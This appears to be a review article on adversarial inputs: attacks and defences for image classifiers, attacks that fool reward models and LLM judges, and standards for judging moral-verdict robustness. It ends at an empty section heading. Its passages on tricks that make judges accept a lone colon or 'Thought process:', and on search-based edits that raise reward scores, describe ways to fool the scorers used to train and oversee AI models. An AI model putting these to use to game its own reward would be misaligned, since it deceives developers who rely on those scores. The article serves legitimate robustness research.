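# Adversarial inputs against learned value judgments and against perception

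## Adversarial images, reward models and AI judges

An adversarial input is one that a person or an automatic search has chosen or altered so that a machine-learning model misjudges it. The idea became well known through image recognition, where an attacker can change the label a program gives a photograph by altering the pixels too slightly for people to notice. Some newer models output assessments instead of labels. Reward models score a chatbot's answers during its training, and AI judges are language models instructed to grade answers, compare them, or decide who behaved badly in a quarrel. Attackers can fool these models too, and because developers use the scores to train and select other models, a flaw in one scorer can affect those models as well.

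A model's output is a perceptual judgment if it is about what an image or other sensory input shows, and a value judgment if it is about what is better, preferred or morally right. Most of the vocabulary for attacks on value judgments comes from older work on adversarial images.

### How small changes add up

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues coined the term "adversarial examples". They studied neural networks, programs that learn from examples by adjusting a very large number of numerical weights. A network that classifies images takes in the brightness of every pixel and returns a label. The researchers picked an image and a wrong label, then had a computer search for the smallest change to the pixels that would make the network return that label. The search worked on every image they tried. In one set of photographs that the network had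 labelled correctly, it labelled every altered copy "ostrich".

The effect was hard to dismiss as a quirk, because the same altered images often fooled other networks, including ones with a different design or different training pictures. Random noise also did far less damage. When noise made handwritten digits almost unreadable to a person, the network still labeled them correctly about half the time. It labeled none correctly after a much smaller, calculated change, so the direction of a change matters much more than its size.

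Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, offered an explanation that needs only multiplication. Take the simplest possible scorer, a linear one, which multiplies each input number by a weight and adds up the products. A total above zero means "cat" and a total below zero means "not a cat". The attacker may change each input by a tiny amount ε and no more. The best plan is to raise every input that has a positive weight and lower every input that has a negative one, because then every change pushes the total the same way. With n inputs and weights of average size m, the total moves by ε × m × n. For 1,000 inputs, weights of size 0.5 and a shift of 0.01 each:

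$$0.01 \times 0.5 \times 1{,}000 = 5$$

The image's score has risen from −3 to +2, so it is now classified as a cat, although no input has changed by more than 0.01. If the attacker had chosen the directions at random, the changes would mostly have cancelled out, and the score would typically have moved by about 0.16. The effect grows with the number of inputs. With 4,000 inputs, the same shift of 0.01 moves the score by 20.

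Real networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are nearly linear around any given image. Their attack, the fast gradient sign method, is based on that assumption. It calculates which direction of change in each pixel increases the network's error, then moves every pixel one small step in that direction. The attack works well, but *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that the altered image usually falls outside the linear region of the original, which contradicts the strict form of the explanation. The sum above is still a good intuition for why an input with many parts is easy to manipulate.

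Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) explain in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that researchers require the change to be small because they assume a small enough change won't alter the true label. A cat with every pixel shifted slightly is still a cat, so if the model's label changes, the model has made a mistake, and no human needs to confirm it.

### From pairs of answers to a score

Reward models come from reinforcement learning from human feedback. Developers collect two answers to the same prompt and ask a person which is better. They use many thousands of these comparisons to train a reward model, which gives any response a numerical score, and then adjust the chatbot towards responses that score highly. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), developers usually build a reward model by adding one small linear layer on top of an existing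 language model's final internal state, so the last step is a weighted sum like the one above. Large systems use the same design. For example, the reward model in *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a report on building a family of reasoning models, is a 72-billion-parameter language model with a linear layer on its last hidden layer.

No annotator ever says what number a response deserves. The training data contain only "this one over that one", and a formula named after the statisticians Bradley and Terry turns scores into such comparisons. If response A has score r_A and response B has score r_B, the probability that a person prefers A is

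$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Training adjusts the weights so that this probability is high for the choices people made. The developer minimises −log P, a penalty that is small when the preferred response scores well above the other and grows as its relative score falls. The formula uses only the difference between the scores, so adding 100 to every score would change nothing, and a score of 7 is meaningful only in comparison with another score. The useful quantity is the margin, which is how far a judgment is from flipping. For a reward model, the margin is the gap between the two scores.

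Suppose the better of two answers scores 3 and the worse one scores 1. The gap is 2, and the formula gives 88% confidence in the better answer. An attacker then edits the worse answer in a way that adds 2.5 to its score without improving it. Its score is now 3.5, so the gap is −0.5, confidence in the better answer drops to 38%, and the model ranks the worse answer higher.

A weaker edit, worth 1.5, would have left a gap of 0.5 and a confidence of 62%. The ranking would be unchanged, so a simple count of errors would show no damage, but most of the margin would be gone. Zang, Wei and colleagues (2025) measure this loss of confidence directly in *Reward Auditor*, arguing that a reward model can rank a pair correctly and still have dangerously low confidence in that ranking. A test's result also depends on the margins of the pairs it uses. If the two answers start 0.2 apart, an edit worth 0.3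 is enough to reverse the ranking, so a benchmark full of close pairs will make almost any reward model look fragile.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists several ways the formula simplifies human preference. The formula cannot express a tie, it assumes that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C, and it combines helpfulness, safety and accuracy into one number, so a gain on one can hide a loss on another. The labels are also imperfect. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that two reasonable annotators may disagree, and that an annotator may reward a confident tone when the answer is wrong. A reward model trained on such labels may score answers higher for a confident tone.

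An attacker can change a pixel's value by 0.01. The US standards agency NIST (2025) points out that images form a continuous domain, where an attacker can apply gradient methods directly. Text is very different, because someone attacking a text scorer has to swap, delete or insert whole characters, words or sentences, and people can usually see the result.

### Language models as judges

An LLM judge is an ordinary large language model (LLM) that a developer prompts with instructions and the text to assess, so unlike a reward model, it doesn't need its own training run. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) was the first systematic study of the practice. In the study, GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, agreed with human voters more than 80% of the time, about as often as the humans agreed with each other. This result did much to make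 human graders seem unnecessary.

A pointwise judge scores one text alone, for instance from 1 to 10, while a pairwise judge chooses between two texts. Zheng and colleagues prompt their pairwise judge to give a short explanation and then a verdict of A, B or tie. They instruct it to weigh qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and depth, and to ignore the length and order of the answers. Comparing every pair of ten chatbots on one question takes 45 comparisons, and a hundred chatbots take 4,950. Pointwise scoring needs only one judgment per answer, but it can miss a slight difference between two good answers, and its scores are likely to shift when the developer changes the judge model.

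*Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) covers pointwise and pairwise judging with one definition. It defines a judge as a function of the samples under assessment and a context, which includes the instructions, the criteria, any worked examples and the earlier conversation. Judging is pointwise with one sample and pairwise with two, and with more than two the judge produces a ranking. Under this definition, an attacker can alter the text under assessment, or leave it alone and alter the context. Altering only the context has no real counterpart in the classic attack on an image classifier.

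### Preference, correctness and blame

Research on AI judges often treats different tasks as one. Al Masoud and colleagues, for example, describe judges as assessing "quality, safety, or correctness" and survey attacks on all of these together. To assess how brittle value judgments are, we need to distinguish three tasks.

The task so far has been to score preference, by judging which response is better or how good a single response is. A reward model outputs a number, and an LLM judge outputs a grade or a letter. The standard is what people prefer, so the output is a value judgment.

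*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studied judges that receive a question, the correct answer and a model's response, and return YES if the response matches the correct answer and NO if it does not. During training, the model receives a reward of 1 for a YES and 0 for a NO. Many judges returned YES to a response that contained only a colon, or only the words "Thought process:". These judges failed to compare two answers correctly, and whether a colon matches the solution to an algebra problem does not depend on anyone's values.

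*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) examined how language models give moral verdicts. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva took 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Four language models had to blame the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one, or decline to give a verdict. This is also a value judgment, but unlike the reference check it has no answer key, and van Nuenen and Sachdeva consider correctness undefined for judgments of this kind.

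The terminology obscures these differences. Zhao and colleagues call their YES-or-NO checkers "generative reward models", which makes a check of arithmetic sound like a preference score. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* distinguishes more carefully between models that score how good a whole answer is and models that predict whether it ends up correct. But some developers train a Bradley–Terry model on pairs of right and wrong answers, which produces a model that has the form of a preference scorer but judges correctness. It is therefore safer to sort studies by what the model had to judge than by its name or architecture.

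Under that classification, preference scores and moral verdicts are value judgments, but reference checks are not. Results on reference checks are still relevant because the same language models often do all three jobs, and a trick that works in one may work in another. But these results are only indirect evidence, and a high failure rate on reference checks doesn't measure how easily adversarial inputs can override a model's values.

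### Threat models and success rates

A threat model specifies what the attacker may change, what they can see, and how many tries they get. A white-box attack uses access to the model's internals, such as its weights, while a black-box attack uses only the model's outputs. The attack success rate is the share of attacked cases in which the attack reaches its stated goal. A perturbation is any change to an input, whether or not anyone intended harm. The flip rate is the share of cases in which a perturbation changes the verdict, regardless of which verdict was right.

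Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, define a threat model for reward models. As in the worked example above, the attacker edits the response that people rejected, and the attack succeeds when the edited version outscores the response that people chose. One of their attacks, HotFlip, is white-box and uses the model's gradients to propose words that will raise the score. Others make typing errors or plausible word substitutions and keep whatever the model scores higher. Each step tries 256 edited versions, and the search may run for 512 steps, so the model can score versions of a single response up to about 130,000 times. Tamber and colleagues chose this budget because reward models looked misleadingly robust under smaller ones.

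Success rates are therefore hard to compare across studies, and sometimes within one. When Tamber and colleagues insert an irrelevant sentence into a chosen response, they count any rise in the response's score as a success, which is much easier to achieve than outscoring a rival response. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) criticises comparing the best of 392 attempts under one method with a single attempt under another. It likens this to comparing two-year survival in treated patients with three-year survival in a control group.

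Attacks on images usually come with a strict limit, such as a maximum change per pixel. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026) observe in *Position* that researchers almost always let attackers on language models write whatever they like, because nobody has found an equally meaningful limit for text. The size of an edit is a poor guide to how much it changes the meaning, since adding one "not" can reverse a story and a complete rewrite may keep every fact.

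Studies of moral verdicts rely on flip rates because these don't require an answer key, but flip rates do need a baseline. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a judge may give different verdicts on the same input. The noise floor is how often this happens. If a judge changes 8% of its verdicts on repetition, a flip rate of 10% after an edit is weak evidence that the edit had any effect. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva ran each unaltered post three times and used the most common verdict as the baseline. For 200 of the posts, they drew 15 verdicts from each model to measure its consistency. The less consistent a model was on a post, the more likely an edit was to flip its verdict. Repetition therefore roughly measures the margin for a judge that outputs only a word.

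## How easily image recognition is fooled, and which defences have held

Researchers who study image classifiers agreed early on a limit to how much an attacker may change the input, while attacks on text have no agreed limit. The attacker has white-box access and may change every colour value in a picture, but none by more than a fixed amount. Digital images store colour values as whole numbers from 0 to 255, so researchers write the limit as a fraction of 255. The usual limit is 8/255 on CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny photographs in ten classes, and 4/255 on ImageNet, which has larger photographs and 1,000 classes.

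Researchers report a model's clean accuracy, the share of test images it labels correctly when nobody interferes, and its robust accuracy, the share it labels correctly under the strongest attack tried. Rando and colleagues call resistance to small changes to an image's pixels necessary but not sufficient for robustness. For example, an attacker who can put stickers on a road sign doesn't have to keep the pixel changes small.

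### Projected gradient descent

The standard attack repeats the single step of the fast gradient sign method many times. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) argued in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* that this method, projected gradient descent (PGD), is about as strong as any attack that relies on gradients. With the settings that Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) use in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, an attack on a CIFAR-10 image runs as follows:

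1. Shift every colour value by a random amount of at most 8.
2. Run the altered image through the network and calculate, for each value, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the network's error. These slopes are the gradient.
3. Move every value by 2 in the direction that raises the error.
4. If a value is now more than 8 away from the original, pull it back to the limit. This is the projection.
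5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there have been ten rounds.

In symbols, each round is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^{t} + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)\right)$$

Here x^t is the image after t rounds, y is the correct label, θ stands for the network's weights, L measures the error, α is the step size and Π is the projection.

Suppose one pixel's red value is 100 and the attacker can set it anywhere from 92 to 108. The random start puts it at 103. Three upward steps of 2 take it to 109, and the projection returns it to 108. By the fourth round the other pixels have changed too, so lowering the red value may now increase the model's error. If so, the attack moves it down to 106, a correction that a one-step attack can't make.

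PGD improves its attack step by step, so it could get stuck at a weak one. To check, Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The final images differed, but the errors they caused were nearly the same, with no outliers. This is good evidence that PGD usually comes close to the worst case that gradients can find, although it can't rule out a rare, worse image that gradients don't lead to.

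Undefended image classifiers have almost no resistance to adversarial inputs. RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust image classifiers, includes one ordinary CIFAR-10 network for comparison. The network's accuracy is 94.78% on clean images and 0.0% under adversarial attack.

### Training on attacked images

The most successful defence is adversarial training, in which the developer attacks the network throughout its training and teaches it the correct labels for the attacked images. Mądry and colleagues wrote this as a min-max problem:

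$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

In the inner part of the formula, the attacker looks for the change δ that causes the largest error without moving any single value by more than ε. In the outer part, the developer chooses the weights θ that make this worst-case error as small as possible on average over the training images. In practice, the developer runs PGD on each batch of images and then uses the results to update the weights. According to Bartoldson and colleagues, a ten-step attack makes each round of training take about nine times as much computation.

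The attack used in training has to be strong. When Mądry and colleagues trained a network with the one-step attack and a large limit on changes to the image, it learned to handle only the narrow set of images that attack produces and had no resistance to PGD. The network also has to be large. An ordinary classifier only needs to put each training image on the correct side of a boundary, while a robust one needs to put every permitted variation of the image there too, which takes a more complicated boundary. Some small networks trained with PGD returned the same label for every image.

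Their best CIFAR-10 network had a clean accuracy of 87.3%, against 95.2% for the same design with ordinary training. Its accuracy fell to 56.1% under the one-step attack, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. The network was the same each time, so a robust accuracy is meaningful only if we know which attack produced it.

### Defences that failed

Other defences looked just as good when first published, but then failed against better attacks. Often they had made adversarial images harder to find without removing them.

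A defence might round every colour value to the nearest multiple of 16 before the picture reaches the network. The rounding nearly always removes a tiny change to a value, so the gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to follow. A researcher who sees PGD fail might then report that the model is robust. But a change of up to 8 can push almost any value to the next multiple, so images that fool the network still exist within the limit. An attacker who knows about the rounding can calculate the gradient as though the rounding were absent, or use a random search that doesn't need gradients.

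The RobustBench leaderboard contains several such cases. One defence, *k-Winners-Take-All*, which changes how the network's units switch on, had a robust accuracy of 18.50% in the leaderboard's standard test. A longer attack, mostly random search without gradients, reduced that to 7.40%. Four other published defences have robust accuracies between 0% and 1.35%, and two of them appeared at leading conferences.

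The resulting rule is that a defence should be tested against adaptive attacks, which are designed with full knowledge of how that defence works. The rule is hard to enforce because an adaptive attack takes expert time and its quality depends on its designer. Attackers later broke some defences whose inventors had tried to follow the rule. Results from different custom attacks are also hard to compare.

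RobustBench tests every model with AutoAttack, a set of four white-box and black-box attacks that run without tuning. Outsiders can then submit stronger attacks on particular models, and the leaderboard ranks each model by its "best known" robust accuracy, which is the lowest any attack has produced. *MeanSparse* scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, the highest on CIFAR-10. It takes an existing robust network and adds an operation that interferes with gradients. An attack that substituted a smoother operation when calculating the gradients lowered the score to 73.10%, and *MeanSparse* is now second. Another model fell from 71.28% to 64.20% when attackers reused images they had made to fool the network it was built from. Robust accuracy measured this way is an upper limit, since later attacks can lower it but not raise it.

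### The current best figures

The best CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench comes from Bartoldson and colleagues. The ImageNet figures come from Bunzel's *VanillaBench* (2026), which compares 186 robust models with ordinary ones. The newest model on RobustBench dates from 2024, so these records have stood for about two years.

| Benchmark and limit | Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
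| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Method of Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Bartoldson and colleagues | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | *MeanSparse* with a Swin-L network | 78.80% | 62.12% |

The ImageNet figure is probably slightly too high because it was measured with AutoAttack, and the same technique lost two points on CIFAR-10 once someone adapted the attack.

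Making a model robust also lowers its accuracy on ordinary images. The best ImageNet model without a defence reaches 91.0%, which is 12.2 points above the most robust one. Part of that gap comes from the ordinary model's better design and additional training data. When Bunzel compared robust ImageNet models with ordinary ones of matching design, the average gap was 8.5 points.

More computing power makes image classifiers harder to fool, but with sharply diminishing returns. Bartoldson and colleagues trained many models of different sizes to work out how robustness grows with scale, then used that pattern to choose the settings for their best model, which they trained on 300 million artificial images. They predict that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 will level off near 90%. Reaching human performance would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best chips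 of 2024. This estimate extrapolates far beyond any model they trained and assumes that training methods don't improve.

The researchers also examined the 2,629 attacked test images that their best model got wrong, to see why the curve should level off below 100%. Three people and GPT-4 labelled these images. By the researchers' criteria, 727 no longer showed the object in the official label. Some had become unrecognisable. In 39% of the 727, the attacked image looked like a different class, and most of the people made the same mistake as the network. Assuming people would label all the other test images correctly, their average accuracy on the attacked set would be about 90%, close to the predicted ceiling. Excluding the 727 images raises the model's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%.

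The study is small, and all three people in it belonged to the research team, but it weakens the assumption that a small enough change doesn't alter an image's true label. For changes of 8/255 to tiny images, the assumption fails on about 7% of the test set, and the benchmark counts some reasonable answers as errors.

### Guarantees from random noise

Adversarial training gives no proof that a stronger attack won't succeed, but randomized smoothing does, for a different kind of limit on changes to the image. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) worked out its exact guarantee in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. The method adds different random noise to many copies of the image, runs an ordinary classifier on each and returns the most common label.

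This helps because an attacker who shifts the image slightly also shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies slightly, and the old and new clouds mostly overlap. If nearly all the copies in the old cloud were "cat", most of those in the new one must be "cat" as well, whatever the network does internally. The label is therefore certain to stay the same within a radius of

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

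where σ is the strength of the noise, p_A is the share of noisy copies that get the most common label, and p_B is the share that get the runner-up. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle.

Suppose the noise is 0.5, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, and 99% of the copies are labelled "cat". The runner-up can have at most 1%. The function gives 2.326 for 0.99 and −2.326 for 0.01, so

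$$R = \frac{0.5}{2} \times (2.326 + 2.326) \approx 1.16$$

The limit comes from the worst classifier that would still label 99% of the original copies "cat". Cohen and colleagues prove that this classifier is linear, with its boundary at right angles to the attacker's shift. A shift of 0.5 reduces its share of "cat" labels from 99% to about 91%, and a shift of 1.16 reduces it to 50%, at which point another label can win. The radius is a margin, like the gap between two reward scores, but it measures how far the input must move rather than how close the output is to flipping.

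The radius is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the values. Cohen and colleagues explain that a radius of 1.0 would let an attacker change one pixel by 255 levels, 100 pixels by 25 or 1,000 pixels by 8. If the attacker spreads the change evenly over the roughly 150,000 colour values in a standard ImageNet input, a radius of 1.16 allows less than one level per value. The leaderboard's attack can change each value by up to four levels. The guarantee doesn't cover that attack, so certified accuracy isn't directly comparable with the robust accuracies in the table.

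In the 2019 experiments, the best smoothed ImageNet classifier at each radius was correct with a guarantee on 49% of images at a radius of 0.5, 37% at 1.0 and 12% at 3.0. A larger radius generally needs more noise, which obscures the object as well as the attack. The classifier that did best at 0.5 had a clean accuracy of 67%, compared with 44% for the one that did best at 3.0.

*Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) addresses this trade-off by varying the noise level between images, because no single level works well at every radius. It also uses an image-generating model to remove much of the noise from each copy before classification. Each certificate still requires 10,000 noisy copies. The share of copies that get each label can't be calculated exactly for a large network, so the method estimates it from this sample, with a 0.1% chance of error. Even if all 10,000 copies get the same label,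 the sample only supports a share of at least about 99.93%, which limits the radius to about 1.6 at a noise level of 0.5.

### Models that read images and text

Most of this work concerns classifiers with a fixed list of labels. Vision-language models, which include the main commercial chatbots, take both images and text as input and answer in text. Outsiders can't see the commercial models' weights, so attackers usually craft an image against open models and rely on the tendency of adversarial images to fool other networks too.

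Altered images can still fool fairly recent systems. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) includes an altered photograph of a panda that a GPT-5-series model, Gemini 3.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 all described as a dog. Such examples show that the attack is possible but not how often it succeeds.

*On Success and Simplicity* (2026) gives success rates for attacks that alter both a picture and its caption before asking a model whether the two match. An attack called SGA, prepared on a much smaller open model, succeeded 69% of the time against both GPT-4.1 nano and the somewhat larger GPT-4.1 mini. Against the newer GPT-5 nano and GPT-5 mini, it succeeded 33% and 47% of the time. A stronger attack, SimVLA, succeeded 69% to 94% of the time against three open models.

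Attack success rates vary widely with the model and the attacker's goal. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) cites an attack with a reported success rate above 90% on GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1. In *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026), attacks that had to produce one particular wrong answer worked about 2% of the time on Microsoft's Phi-3.5-Vision and at least 26% of the time on Apple's FastVLM. The low figure for Phi-3.5-Vision may reflect real robustness, but the history of image defences suggests that an attack designed for that model might do much better. Rando and colleagues point out that companies update commercial models without announcement, so nobody can be sure of repeating a measurement on the same model.

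### What altered images do to people

People are much harder to fool, but the same images do affect them. *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too* (Elsayed and Mozer, 2024) describes experiments at Google DeepMind in which researchers altered one photograph of a vase of flowers in two ways, so that a network classified one version as a cat and the other as a truck. They showed people both versions and asked which was more cat-like. Neither looked like a cat, and participants typically felt they were choosing arbitrarily, but they chose the "cat" version reliably more than half the time, even when no pixel had changed by more than 2 levels out of 255.

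The question forced people to choose, so the experiment could detect a very weak influence. Participants still saw a vase even though the network no longer classified the image as one. The result is evidence that people can also see some of what networks respond to in these images, but it doesn't mean that a subtle attack can make a person misidentify an object.

Adversarial images can affect people more strongly under other conditions. Bartoldson and colleagues summarise a 2018 experiment in which images made against ordinary networks fooled people only when they had very little time to look. Gaziv and colleagues found in 2023 that people were easier to fool with images made against an adversarially trained network, and that extra viewing time didn't always help. This fits the 727 invalid images, which also came from attacks on a robust network. Many of the faint patterns that fool an ordinary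 network don't work on a robust one, so the attack has to add something closer to a real feature of the wrong object.

Bartoldson and colleagues cite Guo and colleagues (2022) for the finding that neurons in the visual system of monkeys are also susceptible to adversarial images. This makes it less likely that the weakness is limited to artificial networks. It doesn't show that monkeys are fooled as easily as undefended classifiers, because a change in how individual neurons respond may not lead the animal to a wrong decision.

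Despite these similarities, a robust network can categorize images differently from people. For *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to create 1,008 pictures on which two robust ImageNet classifiers confidently disagreed, one answering "lion", for instance, and the other "race car". Sixty people then chose between the two labels, with ten people judging each picture. The majority view of the other nine predicted a person's choice about 86% of the time, compared with about 50% for each of the four classifiers in the study.

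The test's design guaranteed the 50% average, because the two classifiers always disagreed and so exactly one of them matched any given person's choice. One classifier could still have matched people well at the expense of the others, but none did. A fairer comparison comes from 17 other robust classifiers that Reznik and colleagues had not used to make the pictures. These agreed with individual participants 67% of the time, while participants agreed with one another 81% of the time. The more robust of the 17 matched people no better than the rest. Adversarial training controls a network's answers only in a small region around ordinary photographs, and these pictures lay outside it.

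## When a changed value judgment counts as an error

We can nearly always tell whether a new image label is a mistake by checking it against the unchanged object, but value judgments have no such object to check against. Suppose a language model reads a story about a quarrel between two sisters and blames the older one, then blames the younger one after someone rewrites the story. If the rewrite left everything relevant unchanged, the model was wrong at least once, but if it added a fact, the new verdict may be an improvement. To tell these cases apart, we need to know which details matter, which is partly a moral question.

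Most researchers avoid the problem by comparing models with people. *Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, reviewed 69 papers that evaluate the moral competence of language models. Of these, 52 scored verdicts against a reference standard, such as the answers of crowd workers or experts. Snoswell and colleagues object that reasonable people disagree on many moral questions, so those questions have no single right answer to score against. Only 28 of the papers checked whether a model was consistent across similar or repeated cases, and only 10 checked whether its verdicts were within the range of reasonable opinion.

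In vision, a changed label counts as an error because the object itself hasn't changed. For value judgments, four standards could plausibly serve as the reference instead: agreement with a human panel, agreement with what people would endorse on reflection, invariance to irrelevant changes, and correct ordering.

### What each standard can and can't detect

A human panel is the easiest standard to apply. Researchers show people the altered text and count the model as wrong if its verdict differs from the majority's. This standard is close to the purpose of preference scores, because developers train reward models to predict people's choices. A panel can also expose a model that is consistent but has bizarre values. However, panelists often disagree. The human voters in the study by Zheng and colleagues agreed with each other only about 80% of the time, so researchers can count a model as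 wrong on many comparisons where it merely sides with a reasonable minority. Majorities can also be wrong, as a panel drawn from a slave-owning town would have been about slavery. If an attacker's text fools both the panel and the model, the researchers will record no error.

Under the standard of endorsement on reflection, a verdict is right if people would stand by it after learning the facts, hearing the arguments and taking their time. This lets us say that a majority is mistaken, or that a clever speech tricked its audience. But nobody can observe what people would think under ideal conditions. Researchers can only approximate those conditions, for instance by recruiting experts or making participants wait before answering. People who hear the same arguments in a different order may also reach different conclusions.

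Testing for invariance can reveal errors even when nobody knows the right answer. Demaree-Cotton (2016), in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, points out that two inconsistent beliefs can't both be true. If a judge calls an act wrong in one wording and permissible in another, and the difference in wording is irrelevant, at least one of the verdicts is an error. The minimum error rate is therefore half the flip rate. If 20 of 100 cases flip, at least 20 of the 200 verdicts, or 10%, are wrong. The true rate could be far higher, since a judge can also give the same wrong verdict both times.

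But it can be hard to decide which changes are irrelevant. Demaree-Cotton discusses an experiment in which people read about a person who could shoot one captive to save the others. Among non-philosophers, 53% thought the person was obliged to shoot when he was called "Jim", but only 19% thought so when the person was "you". Philosophers moved the other way, from 9% for "Jim" to 36% for "you". The philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong regards the person's identity as irrelevant, so to him these shifts are large errors. Demaree-Cotton doubts this, because readers know much more about themselves than about Jim, including their motives, their abilities and how they would cope afterwards.

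People's views about what is morally relevant may be steadier than their verdicts. Dabbagh's *Intuitions about moral relevance* discusses a study in which framing did not affect people's intuitions about which properties of a scenario were morally relevant. If that result holds up, researchers could ask a panel which details matter and then test whether changing the other details changes the model's judgment.

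Correct ordering compares two inputs. For a reward model, it means that a text people rejected must not outscore the one they chose. The threat model of Tamber and colleagues is based on this standard. It suits reward models because their scores are meaningful only relative to other scores. But any mistake in the original comparison makes the standard wrong for that pair. If two annotators agree on 80% of pairs, a second annotator would have reversed a fifth of the labels, and a successful attack on one of those pairs may have only moved the model towards an equally common opinion. The attacker's edit might also improve the rejected text, say by adding a missing safety warning, so researchers have to show that it didn't.

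Moral verdicts can have a correct order too. Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, look for orderings that people with very different values could accept. In one scenario, an AI agent monitoring a chemical plant finds a leak, but its instructions are to wait for a legal review. The researchers raise the stakes in five steps, from a contained breach to a spill that would poison a nature reserve and a nearby school. The agent may change its decision at some point, but it mustn't swing back and forth as the harm grows. The researchers call this monotonicity. They also require Pareto viability, meaning the agent must not choose an option if another permitted option is better for everyone involved. Few real disputes have an option that is better for everyone, so Pareto viability leaves most of them undecided.

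### A judge that always says "wrong"

A judge that answers "wrong" to every story has a flip rate and a noise floor of zero. No rewording, distractor or sad tale can change its verdict, even if an attacker has unlimited tries. It is perfectly invariant but useless, because it gives the same verdict on a murder as on giving up a seat on the bus.

Image researchers would notice the equivalent failure in a classifier's robust accuracy. A classifier that always answers "cat" is just as stable, but its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 10%, because only a tenth of the test images show cats. A flip rate doesn't include a check for correctness. Correct ordering has a similar problem. If a reward model scores every response zero, no rejected text ever outscores a chosen one, so researchers also have to confirm that the chosen text scored higher to begin with.

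Libert and colleagues want a model to have a coherent policy, meaning that its verdicts change when the morally relevant features change and otherwise stay the same. They propose four conditions to measure this, but a constant judge, which always gives the same verdict, easily satisfies at least three of them. It satisfies verdict stability because paraphrases don't affect it, monotonicity because its verdict can't swing back and forth, and decisiveness because it gives the same answer every time.

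Only Pareto viability catches it. In some versions of the chemical leak, a manager authorises the agent to intervene, and in others the need to intervene disappears. An agent that always waits is right in the second situation and wrong in the first. Libert and colleagues combine the four conditions with a geometric mean, so a judge with full marks on three and half marks on the fourth would score

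$$(1 \times 1 \times 1 \times 0.5)^{1/4} \approx 0.84$$

out of 1. That is a high score for a judge that pays no attention to the story.

Invariance is better evidence when the output has to fit the particular case. In *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026), researchers asked eight models to list the morally relevant features of a situation. After the researchers added noise, the models often listed a different number of features, although the moral content stayed largely the same. A model usually can't produce a good list without reading the story, but a generic list such as "honesty, harm, fairness" would also stay the same after noise was added.

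In *Normative Robustness as a Frontier for Non-Verifiable Reasoning in LLMs*, Tennant, Henke and colleagues (2026) define moral competence as reaching acceptable verdicts for appropriate moral reasons, and moral robustness as a model's capacity to maintain that competence over time and across contexts. Under this definition, a robust model ignores distractors such as small talk, emotional tone and the user's identity, even when someone presents them persuasively. It must also update its reasoning when it learns of a genuine moral consideration, such as harm to someone or a violation of their rights.

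Value judgments require updating because moral reasoning is defeasible, meaning that new facts can overturn a conclusion that was sound before, whereas a valid mathematical proof stays valid however many premises you add. For example, you should normally keep a promise to meet a friend for coffee, but not if you learn on the way that your child has had a medical emergency.

Their experiments therefore include relevant new considerations as well as irrelevant ones. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) similarly uses changes of context that are known to flip people's moral judgments. Both methods would expose the constant judge, but neither fully determines how far a verdict should move. Tennant and colleagues had a language model write new constraints that weigh against the advice the tested model had given. In one example, the model tells a user to expose a resort's unethical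 practices, and the user replies that there is no WiFi and they are leaving in two hours. This is at least as much a practical obstacle as a moral reason, and the researchers acknowledge that their new considerations often mix the two.

Tennant and colleagues describe their scoring as values-agnostic because they check whether judgments stay consistent, not whether they are correct. This lets them compare models without choosing a moral theory. But a model that judged only by money could score well if it ignored the weather and weighted every reason in proportion to its price. Their definition excludes such a model by requiring acceptable verdicts, but their scoring doesn't check whether verdicts are acceptable.

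### Four changes to a story

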